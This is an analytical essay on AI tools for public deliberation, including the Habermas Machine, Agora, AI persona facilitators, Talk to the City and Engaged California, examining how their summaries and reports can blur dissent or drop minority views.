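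Including dissent can make a text vaguer. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a seven-point ambiguity scale for group statements, with higher numbers for more ambiguous ones. A statement gets a 4 if it balances several views in a way that makes its overall position unclear. "We value both clean air and the needs of people who drive" would be an example. "The city should introduce the charge and exempt disabled drivers" also responds to both sides, but an official could act on it.

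Participants in DeepMind's study rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so vagueness was probably not a serious problem in groups of five. But people may find a statement clear and still interpret it differently. One could test for this by asking each member what the city should do next according to the statement. If their answers conflict, they have endorsed the same statement without agreeing on a policy.

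In one example from the 2022 paper, the system's group statement hides a disagreement. Three people gave their views on whether the UK should lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits, partly because of pollution and road deaths. Another wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones in built-up areas. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," and went on to recommend stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

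Two of the three had asked for at least some lower limits, but the statement leaves this out. It keeps the concern about pollution but drops the change the person wanted because of it. Bakker and colleagues chose the example at random from statements about divisive questions with three opinions, so they did not select it as a failure. The 2022 system had no round of criticism. In the later version, the two could have objected, but they might still have failed to change the result, since the final text only has to win a vote.

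In the session about compulsory voting, one participant still disagreed with the other four at the end and had stopped taking part before the criticisms. Anyone who reads only the final statement would not know this. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous or use it to justify an action that the group did not support.

An organiser could reduce this risk by printing how many members accept the statement, with a short note from those who don't. The rankings don't show this, because a member who dislikes every draft still has to rank one first. The organiser would need to ask each member whether they accept the final text. For the speed limits, a note reading "Two of us would lower some limits" would restore the missing position.

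### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group might lead the machine to write short, bland statements, and that a text based on 1,000 opinions is hard to check. They propose working in stages. With 1,000 residents, the machine would write a statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, which would make it easier to find where a point disappeared.

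But combining statements in stages can make a minority disappear. Suppose 1,000 residents sit at 100 tables of ten, and at every table six want a plain road charge and four want an exemption for disabled drivers. If each table's statement follows its majority, all 100 statements will support the plain charge. The next two stages will then combine statements that all agree, although 40% of the residents wanted the exemption. To prevent this, each table would have to pass on its vote count and its minority's position along with its statement.

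Real decisions would also give people more reason to manipulate the system. The Schulze method makes it harder to gain by ranking statements dishonestly, but members can still exaggerate in the opinions and criticisms they write. The criticisms seem to give dissenters extra weight, so someone who mostly agrees with a draft might pretend to object to it. Tessler and colleagues recommend having testers try to exploit the system before anyone uses it for decisions with real political stakes.

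## Agora and a Dutch climate experiment: putting missing views before participants

Members of a Habermas Machine group never have to hear each other's reasons. Other researchers have used AI to show a wider range of views to people who are still making up their minds. If ten residents discuss the road charge and none is a disabled driver, even a perfect summary of their discussion will probably leave out disabled drivers' views.

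### Agora: recorded voices and predicted support

*Agora*, a paper from March 2026, describes a tool that lets people practise writing a policy others will accept. The views it uses come from 90 people in the United States, a mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their lives, then about the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones.

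A user writes a proposal on one of these subjects, and the tool responds in three steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads every interview and predicts how far each person would support the proposal, from 0 to 100%.
2. The screen shows an avatar for each interviewee, placed along a line according to the prediction.
3. The model picks passages from each recording that explain the predicted position, and the tool joins them into a clip of 60 to 90 seconds in the person's own voice.

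The user can listen to the clips, edit the proposal and run the steps again. For example, someone might vary a proposed minimum wage by state, see several opponents move towards support, and listen to find out why. This gives users more depth than a list of arguments would, because they hear the experiences behind an opinion.

The clips depend on the model's predictions, because it looks for passages that support them. The researchers compared predictions with what interviewees had said about a $30 minimum wage and about putting domestic applicants first, and found an average accuracy of 82%. They checked only these two fixed proposals, whereas users see predictions about proposals they have just written. A wrong prediction could make someone with mixed feelings about the minimum wage sound like a firm opponent, and listeners would have little reason to doubt the clip because it is in her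 own voice. The researchers suggest asking interviewees how well the tool represents them.

### The trial with 44 students

The researchers tested Agora with 44 American university students, who drafted policies on both subjects. Those whose proposals had the most predicted support won $50. Some students used the full tool. The others saw plain icons that moved as they edited, so they knew how support changed but not why.

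Afterwards, the students rated the tool on five scales, including interest, problem-solving and understanding of other people. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the quality of their policies:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3.

V is 1 for a genuine policy and 0 for anything else. S measures how specific the policy is (0 to 3), J how well it gives reasons (0 to 2), and P whether it acknowledges other perspectives (0 or 1).

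| Average score | Full tool | Support figures only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of others (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.72 | 0.032 |
| Acknowledging other perspectives | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Specificity | 1.68 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Justification | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Overall quality | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.053 |

Understanding differed by 0.82 standard deviations, which is large, but the other four rating scales showed no significant difference. Acknowledging other perspectives had a rank-based effect size of 0.52 and accounted for almost four-fifths of the gap in overall quality.

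The design of the comparison partly explains the result for understanding. One item asked whether students understood how the interviewees' opinions and experiences had shaped their responses. Students who saw only icons had no information about those experiences, so they had little basis for agreeing. The written policies are better evidence, though a policy can acknowledge its opponents without offering them anything.

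Both groups ended with about 70–75% predicted support. Some students without the clips reached this level by making their proposals vague, and one described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement". This was a sensible strategy because the bonus rewarded popularity. Hearing people's reasons led students to mention other views more often but did not produce more popular policies.

The trial can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the written summaries beside them. The interviews with students also suggest that a good story makes them take a speaker much more seriously. One student took people seriously when they described their own lives, but dismissed those who only asserted an opinion. People who find it hard to explain a problem could therefore be at a disadvantage even when the tool includes them.

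### Trust in a decision that people voted against

Many of the same researchers then tested whether a similar tool helps people accept a decision they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had 181 people in the United States vote on the two proposals from Agora's interviews and a third that would use race and gender in hiring decisions to reduce inequality.

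The experiment varied whether participants had given a 45-minute AI interview about a week earlier (90 had) and whether they saw a map of the interviewees with voice clips (86 did). People who saw the map had to open three profiles, one each for low, medium and high predicted support, and guess how each person would vote. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against their own vote.

The map increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of the decision by 0.77. The evidence that it made people more willing to comply was weaker (0.34, p = 0.06). The map had no measurable effect on opinions about the policies and did not reliably make people more willing to talk to the other participants.

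These figures apply to people who had not given an interview. For those who had, the effect on trust was 0.18, which is 0.53 lower. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The interviewees had also returned for a second session, while the researchers recruited most of the others separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the smaller figure may be the better guide to a real consultation, where the people who contribute often lose.

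The experiment doesn't show that voices increase trust, because the map combined recordings with text, personal backgrounds and a chart of predicted support, and the comparison group saw none of these. Viewers listened to about six minutes of audio on average. Those who listened more felt more connected to other people, but the researchers report no such link with trust. In interviews, some participants said that seeing how others had voted was what mattered.

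The decisions were also fictional. The researchers fixed the result in advance and, to make it believable, chose for each participant a set of profiles whose average predicted support matched it. One participant rightly suspected that the percentages "were not real" but felt reassured after hearing their own recording on the map, since the recordings were genuine. The same display could therefore make people trust a rigged consultation, so an organiser would need to let someone independent check the count.

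### Two AI facilitators in a Dutch experiment

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested an AI system that introduces missing views during a live discussion. They wanted to reduce group polarisation, the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further after talking. One explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that people who disagree adjust their views to fit in.

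Polarisation in this sense means that a group's average view moves further in the direction it already leaned, not that two camps move apart. Suppose four residents rate the road charge from −3 to +3 and give it 2, 2, 1 and −1, an average of 1. If they give it 2, 2, 2 and 1 after the discussion, they agree more than before, but the group has become more polarised because its average has risen to 1.75.

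The participants were 16 master's students in four groups of four. Each group had two 15-minute discussions in an online chatroom, one about requiring homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance and one about expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. A different AI facilitator took part in each discussion. After every two and a half minutes of conversation, the chat froze for half a minute while the facilitator posted a message.

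The "supportive" facilitator summarised what the group agreed and disagreed about, then suggested a compromise or a next step. The "deliberative" facilitator used personas, which are profiles of typical people who hold a certain view:

1. Before the experiment, a program sorted more than 12,000 responses to a national climate consultation into clusters, and a language model wrote a persona for each cluster.
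2. During the discussion, the model compared the conversation with the personas and chose one whose perspective was missing.
3. It took on that persona to find points such a person would dispute, then searched a collection of documents for evidence.
4. It posted a card describing the persona and why the perspective was missing, followed by counterarguments. In later rounds, it avoided personas and arguments it had already used.

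With the deliberative facilitator, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups' average views became more moderate. With the supportive facilitator, two of the four groups became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Similar numbers of students moved against their group's leaning with each facilitator, so the deliberative one seems mainly to have kept people where they were.

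Students said the deliberative facilitator did more to help them understand other opinions and consider the public good, and to stop a few people from dominating. They also learned more and were more satisfied. The supportive facilitator was better at finding common ground. Students reported no clear difference in respect or empathy for other opinions.

Xia and colleagues call these findings descriptive, which is appropriate because the experiment had only four groups of students. It also had no comparison group that held the discussion without AI. Groups that lean one way often lean further after discussion, so the supportive facilitator may not have caused the shift, even though it didn't prevent it. A facilitator that keeps arguing against the group will tend to make it more moderate whether or not its arguments are good, and becoming more moderate is not an improvement if the group was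 right to oppose a policy.

It is also unclear whether the personas were necessary. Students rated the deliberative facilitator at 5.17 for balancing the arguments, compared with 3.98 for the supportive one. The difference was smaller for reducing the pressure to conform (4.50 compared with 3.86). The researchers think an AI persona may lack the social presence of a real group member. If the benefit comes mainly from the arguments, the facilitator could quote someone who made the argument in the national consultation instead of inventing a speaker. A larger trial could compare personas with real quotations.

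### Whether personas keep their differences

A persona can add to the range of a discussion only if it keeps representing its view. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, August 2026) cites a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which models with assigned personas grew more alike as they debated, though Flechtner's own results are more complicated.

He analysed 1,320 discussions among groups of five models without personas, on 12 subjects from real citizens' assemblies. Before and after each discussion, the models rated statements about the issue and ranked possible policies, as the assembly members had done. The average distance between two members' answers began at about 6.5 for the models and 18.8 for people, so the models had little room to converge. After discussion, it had fallen by 1.21 for people and risen by 0.26 to 0.37 for the models. The models dated from late 2025, and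 newer ones might behave differently.

In a pilot of 60 discussions, each model received a persona based on a cluster of real assembly members. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. The method encourages this because it builds each persona from the five statements on which a cluster differed most from the average. It also ignores cluster size. On one subject, the largest cluster, with 14 people, and the smallest, with one, each got one persona.

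Flechtner also measured whether the discussions made the groups' reasoning more consistent, using the Deliberative Reason Index:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |r(reasons) − r(policies)| across all pairs.

For each pair of members, r(reasons) is the correlation between their ratings of the statements, and r(policies) is the correlation between their policy rankings. If two members' reasons correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.3, the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, whereas it would be 1 if the two correlations were equal. People can therefore disagree about a policy and still score well, as long as their reasons differ to the same extent.

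The index rose by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies but did not reliably change in the persona groups (−0.058, p = 0.456). The personas' ratings of the statements became more alike, but their policy rankings did not. This partly supports the claim that personas drift together, though the pilot was small, with three subjects and two models.

The pilot is only an indirect test of the Dutch method. Its personas talked to each other, whereas the Dutch facilitator talked to people. The facilitator could also change persona between rounds, which left less time for drift. Flechtner did not test mixed groups of people and models.

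A persona may also be inaccurate from the start, as Spangher and colleagues found with models' comments on regulations. Basing personas on a survey should help, but the students would have had trouble noticing mistakes, because the facilitator chose perspectives that nobody in the discussion was expressing.

### Who may speak for an absent group

Flechtner argues that people can use a language model as a tool for their reasoning, but that a group should not treat it as a member whose reasoning carries its own weight. A persona can serve as a tool by raising a question the group can investigate, such as "Has anyone considered drivers who can't board a bus?" But if it says "As a disabled driver, I would accept a discount", it speaks as a member, with an authority that no disabled driver has given it.

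It would be reasonable to let a persona raise an objection but never withdraw one or agree to a compromise. Otherwise, the group could believe it had reached a settlement with people it never consulted. An objection may also be less persuasive when it comes from a model. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the institute DemocracyNext, point to Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the abortion laws was among the most consequential moments. They accept that personas can help test draft recommendations, but do not accept them as a replacement for such testimony.

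Agora's recordings represent people more credibly because a real person is speaking. But the interviewee never saw the proposal the user wrote, so their support for it is still only the model's prediction. In the trust experiment, interviewees could dispute the tool's prediction about them. An organiser could go further and let interviewees approve their clips before anyone else hears them.

For the road charge, the city should first invite disabled drivers, and pay for their transport if necessary. If they can't come, it could play their recordings or read out their comments, with their permission. A persona makes sense only when neither is possible, and the city should label it clearly and have someone from the group it describes check it.

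### Whether people become better at deliberating

Chwalisz and colleagues also argue that citizens' assemblies have a purpose beyond their recommendations, because members practise skills that weaken without use. The paper calls these skills "deliberative muscles" and lists seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. A good tool should leave people better at deliberating.

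Their test, from the scientist David Krakauer, is how well people can do a task once the tool is gone. A complementary tool improves their skill, as practice with an abacus improves arithmetic, while a competitive tool weakens it. Using AI to translate speech takes away almost no useful practice. Having it draft a summary for members to correct takes away some, though the time saved may be worth it. But if AI decides what a discussion meant, members no longer do the interpretation that made it deliberation.

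By this standard, pointing out a neglected perspective is complementary, while simulating a person in place of real testimony is competitive. The Dutch facilitator did both, since it identified the gap and then supplied the missing arguments. To give students more practice, the facilitator could show the card first and ask them to work out the person's objections before posting its own.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly reason from principles because few tools have gone through such a test. They cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading made people perform worse once the help stopped, but it tested individual tasks, not group discussions. One of the four authors co-founded Dembrane, whose software provides several of the paper's favourable examples.

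To gather better evidence, they propose following participants over time with surveys, interviews and observation. Researchers could also run a more direct experiment based on their definition, randomly assigning groups to deliberate with or without a tool, then bringing everyone back a few months later to discuss a new subject without it. Judges who didn't know which groups had used the tool would rate how well members listened, gave reasons and responded to objections. Higher ratings for the groups that had used it would be evidence of a lasting benefit, while lower ratings would suggest that those groups had come to depend on it.

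Agora's trial does not meet this standard, because the students wrote all their policies in one session with the tool in front of them. The researchers say they don't know whether the gains last or whether Agora improves later face-to-face discussions. They did ask students to list the benefits and drawbacks of each policy before and after the task, but the main results do not compare those lists. Comparing them would at least show whether students could remember more arguments without the tool's help.

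A tool could fail the test and still be worth using if it led to much better decisions. Chwalisz and colleagues note that a calculator may weaken mental arithmetic but make more advanced mathematics possible. The test also matters less for a consultation where residents spend ten minutes writing a comment, because they would get little practice at deliberating even without AI.

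## Talk to the City and Engaged California: reports from public comments to government

In many consultations, residents write a comment and never meet each other. The government then learns what they think from a report, and nobody is in the room to point out what it leaves out. Talk to the City, an open-source program from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, produces such reports from free text, including survey answers and interview transcripts. Two of its developers, Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?*, describe four steps, which relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 models:

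1. A language model reads all the responses and draws up a list of topics, each with subtopics.
2. The model extracts the main claims from each response and files them under a subtopic, together with the text they came from.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic, merges those that mean the same thing and combines their quotations.
4. The program sorts the topics by number of claims and produces an interactive report, in which readers can go from a claim to the quotations behind it.

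According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a report on about 100 paragraph-long responses usually costs less than $10.

### Following one comment through the program

Suppose a resident writes, "I'd support the road charge, but only if bus fares come down first. And Mill Street station needs a lift, because my son can't get his wheelchair up the stairs." This comment contains two claims, the first of which is conditional.

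| Step | A good result | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Listing topics | The list has subtopics for the charge and for access to stations | The lift, if so few people mention stations that the list omits them |
| Extracting claims | "The city should introduce the charge if bus fares fall first" and "Mill Street station needs a lift" | The condition, if the model records "The city should introduce the charge" and "Bus fares should fall" as separate claims |
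| Merging | The first claim joins others with the same condition | The condition, if the model merges the claim with unconditional support; the lift, if it becomes part of "Public transport should improve" |
| Sorting | Both claims appear with the resident's own words | Nothing, but the lift may be near the end, where few officials will read it |

Splitting the comment into separate claims, as in the second row, is the hardest mistake to notice because the resident does want lower fares and would support the charge. But an official could count her as a supporter and leave fares alone. Talk to the City's *tttc-turbo documentation* calls the program's claims "atomic", and breaking comments into small units makes this mistake more likely.

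A reader who opens the quotation may find the missing condition there, as long as the quotation includes the words "but only if". Whoever runs the program can change the length of the quotations, the number of topics and how readily the model merges claims, so two officials could get noticeably different reports from the same comments.

*Traceability* also works in only one direction here. A reader can go from a claim to a comment, but if the model extracted nothing about the lift, the reader has no claim to start from. An organiser could fix this by also listing every comment with the claims the model took from it, so that readers could see what the report had missed.

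In late 2023, organisers in Taiwan used the program to analyse more than 2,000 opinions from over 400 participants in a series of workshops on AI. One version of the report wrongly merged comments into a claim that technology might reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. One of the comments asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer visits by patients, and another asked whether fewer people would need to accompany patients.

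Turan and McKenzie attribute such mistakes to a trade-off between brevity and clarity. A short list of topics is easier to read but forces the model to combine ideas that only partly overlap. For Taiwan they kept the long list, in which the model had used the maximum of ten subtopics per topic.

### Twelve interviews in Michigan

The best-documented use of Talk to the City, and one of the smallest, was by Silent Cry, a non-profit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families. Silent Cry wanted to show lawmakers what its community needed. In the summer of 2023, twelve people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison, gave video interviews about the problems they faced and possible solutions. Talk to the City extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video, and the resulting report linked them to clips of the speakers.

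The participants then reviewed the claims and flagged 26 of them, or 4.9%. The team corrected seven that were inaccurate and four that were under the wrong topic, and deleted 15 that participants wanted removed, some because they were duplicates. Half of the participants flagged nothing, but one flagged five of 37 claims. According to the process card, the model had also used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms.

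Turan and McKenzie write that this error rate exceeded their expectations of accuracy. But the review covered only what was in the report, so the rate doesn't include omissions. For example, no version of the report included one woman's story among the quotations about access to housing. She described leaving prison and failing to find housing although she had done everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her.

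A claim such as "there needs to be better access to housing" would count as correct in the participants' review, yet it has very little depth. The story even suggests a policy of letting people take over abandoned houses if they repair them. Turan and McKenzie acknowledge that GPT-4 was better at identifying broad themes than at picking out the details that make an issue human. Newer models may be better at picking out these details, but an evaluation would have to check for missing stories as well as wrong claims.

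Asking participants to check the result is still a good idea, and it needn't be limited to small groups. The 12 participants averaged 44 claims each because they gave long interviews. In a written consultation, most people would have only two or three to check, and the organiser could ask, "Did we leave out anything important?"

### Engaged California after the Los Angeles fires

California's government has used language models for similar work since 2025. Engaged California, a program run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, began with people affected by the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025. Between March and 16 May, participants rated how important it was to discuss each of ten disaster-related topics and wrote about what they needed.

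According to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*, staff used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for themes and disagreements in the comments. They tried several prompts and focused on answers that came up often regardless of how the prompt was worded. This is a sensible precaution, but it may filter out minority views, because a theme few people mention is less likely to appear every time.

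The published summary still included some sharp disagreements. It quoted residents for and against natural gas in new homes, and for and against denser housing. It also quoted someone who wanted the state to buy out homeowners and turn the most dangerous areas back into wilderness. Engaged California's *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery* shows each comment as a dot on a chart and lets anyone download the full dataset, so readers can look for views the summary missed.

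In the next step, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, community, policy and disaster relief leaders condensed 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, partly with generative AI. This step is harder to check because the account doesn't give the rule they used to choose the options. One option, "Increased housing density and expedited permits", combined two ideas, so a resident who wanted faster permits but feared more crowding in a fire zone had no good way to vote on it.

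Participants then discussed the options and rated them from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Five made the final action plan:

| Priority | Average support |
|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% |
| Strengthen emergency communication | 86% |
| Help people find financial support | 82% |
| Provide dedicated teams for permits | 82% |

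An average score doesn't show whether people are divided. If strong opposition counts as 0 and strong support as 100, an option would score 82% if everyone rated it 82, or if 82% of people strongly supported it and 18% strongly opposed it. The website plots the individual votes, so readers can tell these cases apart.

It is less clear how many people voted. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) reported nearly 8,000 sign-ups by July, and the Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* says that the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents. The published total of 3,977 votes covers all 19 options, an average of 209 per option, so there would have been only about 209 voters if everyone had rated every option. The number was probably higher because some people likely skipped options, but it could still have been far below 3,000.

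The state published a response to each of the five priorities, listing what the state, county, city and utilities were doing. Some of this work had started before the vote. For example, Newsom signed the order to speed up the burial of power lines in March 2025, when residents were only beginning to comment. The list therefore shows that the government was working on things residents wanted, but not that their votes changed its plans. A response to all 19 options, with reasons for any rejections, would be more informative.

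In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praises the pilot for its speed, its civil discussions and the link between the recommendations and what participants wrote. He also calls for more representative recruitment, payment for participants and clearer records of how officials use the results. He argues that a short exchange of written comments made sense for displaced people but is generally not enough to resolve difficult trade-offs. Weinberg is a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which the state lists among its partners on the project, so his assessment is not fully independent.

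### How staff checked the AI's themes

The state gave a more detailed account of its second consultation, which asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. The Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that staff first planned to rank the most popular solutions. They had a language model extract a problem and a solution from each comment to count the solutions. This didn't work because the comments contained too much context and too many overlapping ideas, so staff dropped the ranking and organised the comments by theme.

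Engaged California had people choose the topics instead of leaving that to a model, as Talk to the City does. Researchers read a random sample of comments and drew up a list of categories, which became 10 themes and 65 subthemes. A language model then applied the list to the remaining comments. Data engineers compared its labels with the researchers' labels, checked random samples, and looked for themes that overlapped or that the model used too often. Most comments received no more than four subthemes, but the model gave some comments all 65. The team improved the definitions and the prompt, then labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

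This was a careful process, and giving up the ranking was better than publishing unreliable counts. But a random sample can miss rare concerns. If five employees raise a problem and the researchers read a tenth of the comments, the chance that none of the five is in the sample is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

The list would then probably have no category for that problem, and a model that only applies the list couldn't add one. Some of the comments with 65 labels may not have fitted any category. A better prompt would let the model answer "none of these", and staff could read the comments that got this answer and extend the list.

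The Office of Data and Innovation doesn't report how often the AI's labels matched the researchers'. A single percentage would not be enough anyway. Suppose researchers find that 15 of 100 comments mention disabled drivers. The model applies the label to ten comments, nine of them correctly. It has missed six comments and wrongly labelled one, so it agrees with the researchers on 93 out of 100, which sounds excellent. Two other measures are more useful:

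- Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, here 9/10 = 90%.
- Recall is the share of the relevant comments that the model found, here 9/15 = 60%.

Researchers often combine them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.72.

Recall is the most important measure for minority views. An official choosing between California's method and Consult, the UK government's tool for sorting consultation responses into themes, would need recall for each theme, because a good average can hide a rare theme that the model usually misses. People also disagree about how to label comments, so two researchers should label the same sample independently to show how much agreement is realistic.

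An outside team could do this test in California. Officials told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that they had made the raw data available for independent analysis and that they also consider publishing the code and methods a key principle. The state keeps its prompts under version control, so auditors could see exactly which instructions and model produced the labels.

### Asking all Californians about AI

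In May 2026, the state opened its third consultation to every resident, asking how AI was affecting their work and the economy and what the government should do about it (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). The state planned for a smaller group that reflected its workforce to discuss the ideas in live forums later in the summer (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*). An executive order required state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". This leaves agencies plenty of discretion, but it let participants know in advance who was supposed to use the results.

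*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. None of these themes is specifically about jobs, which were the subject of the consultation.

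Residents may have cared more about other things, which a poll limited to questions about work would have missed. But the ranking could also depend on how the analysts divided the comments. Suppose 30 people write about layoffs, 25 about retraining, 20 about wages and 40 about holding companies accountable. Accountability comes first if each topic is a separate theme, but if the first three are combined into a theme called "jobs", that theme comes first with 75 comments. Readers need to see the subthemes and their sizes to interpret a list of top priorities.

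It is too early to judge what the state will do with the findings, which the governor's office says will help guide policy. AB 2103, a bill from the 2025–26 session, would make the state's response easier to track. The bill would require annual reports on each consultation, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. These would cover the participants' demographics, their recommendations and what happened to the previous year's recommendations.

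### Whether minority positions survive

Weinberg (2026) claims in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that tools such as Polis, Talk to the City and those in Engaged California can organise thousands of contributions while "preserving minority positions that would otherwise be submerged". He supports this partly with the scale of their use, such as the analysis of more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute in Fort Collins, Colorado. Although this shows that the tools can process many comments, it doesn't show that they keep the unusual ones.

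The same essay later warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon viewpoints. In Weinberg's example, 200 out of 10,000 people worry about how a transit plan will affect an immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary turns this into "community impact" or drops it. This warning is compatible with the essay's earlier statement if the earlier one describes what a well-designed tool could do and the warning describes what usually happens. The evidence fits the warning better. Talk to the City left the story of the abandoned house out of its housing quotations, and in the DeliberationBank study, language-model summaries represented minority opinions less well than others.

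California's record is more mixed. The summary of residents' comments includes the view that some burned areas should return to wilderness, and the public dataset contains every comment. But a view in the dataset may not appear among the 19 options or the five priorities, the parts a busy official is most likely to read.

The claim also depends on what would have happened without AI. One person could read the 1,289 comments about the fires in about 64 hours, at three minutes each, so the realistic alternative was a summary by staff, who might also have overlooked rare views. In a much larger consultation, many comments might go unread without AI.

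Weinberg proposes that governments use a tool only after independent evaluators have shown that it protects dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people do. The fire comments would be good material for such a test. Researchers could choose 50 comments whose views few others shared, then look for those views in the AI's themes, in the 19 options and in a report by analysts who had not used AI. The comparison would show how many views disappeared and at which stage.

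### Who is willing to take part

A report can include only the views of people who contributed, and the use of AI may discourage some people from contributing. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes a survey experiment run in February 2025 with 1,850 people who matched the German adult population on age, gender, region and education. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

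Each respondent read descriptions of six of 12 tasks in running an online discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions or checking facts. The survey randomly attributed three to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality they expected, including whether the process would be fair and make room for diverse views.

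| Result | People do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

On the seven-point scales, AI lowered interest by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. People were especially hesitant about using AI to process information and arguments, which is what Talk to the City mainly does. They rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts.

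The researchers asked those who had shown no interest in at least one AI task for their reasons. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. (A language model sorted their answers into categories.)

People who thought AI was riskier for society lost more interest in taking part. For each additional point on the scale of perceived risk, the effect of AI on their interest was 0.13 points more negative. If other attitudes are average, someone two points above the average on perceived risk would lose about 0.56 points of interest, while someone two points below it would lose only 0.04. Income and education made no clear difference to people's interest, so an organiser who balances participants by education and income could still end up with too few people who distrust AI.

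This matters most when the subject is AI itself. If worried residents stayed away from California's 2026 consultation because AI would analyse their answers, the report would understate their concerns. Many worried people evidently did take part, since the leading themes are all about controlling AI or limiting its harm, but the themes don't indicate how many stayed away.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do. Expressing interest is much easier than acting on it. In Los Angeles, the state invited more than 3,000 people, but the average option received 209 votes. Sharoff points out that the German respondents never saw any output from an AI system. People who try one may like it better. Participants in the Habermas Machine study, for example, preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But they had already agreed to join a study, so their preference doesn't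 indicate how many others would have stayed away at the mention of AI.

Respondents also compared AI with people, whereas a city with 5,000 comments may have to choose between using AI and leaving some unread. In the experiment, either AI or people did the whole of each task. In California, a model applied categories written by researchers, and staff checked the results. The experiment can't show whether that arrangement would reassure sceptics, or whether the effect would be the same outside Germany.

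Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing whether people accept a real invitation to take part. A city could do this in its next consultation by randomly sending each resident one of two accurate invitations. Both would say that AI will help sort the comments, but one would add that staff will check the themes and that residents can correct the claims drawn from their own comments. If more sceptics responded to the longer invitation, the checks would be broadening participation as well as making the report more accurate.
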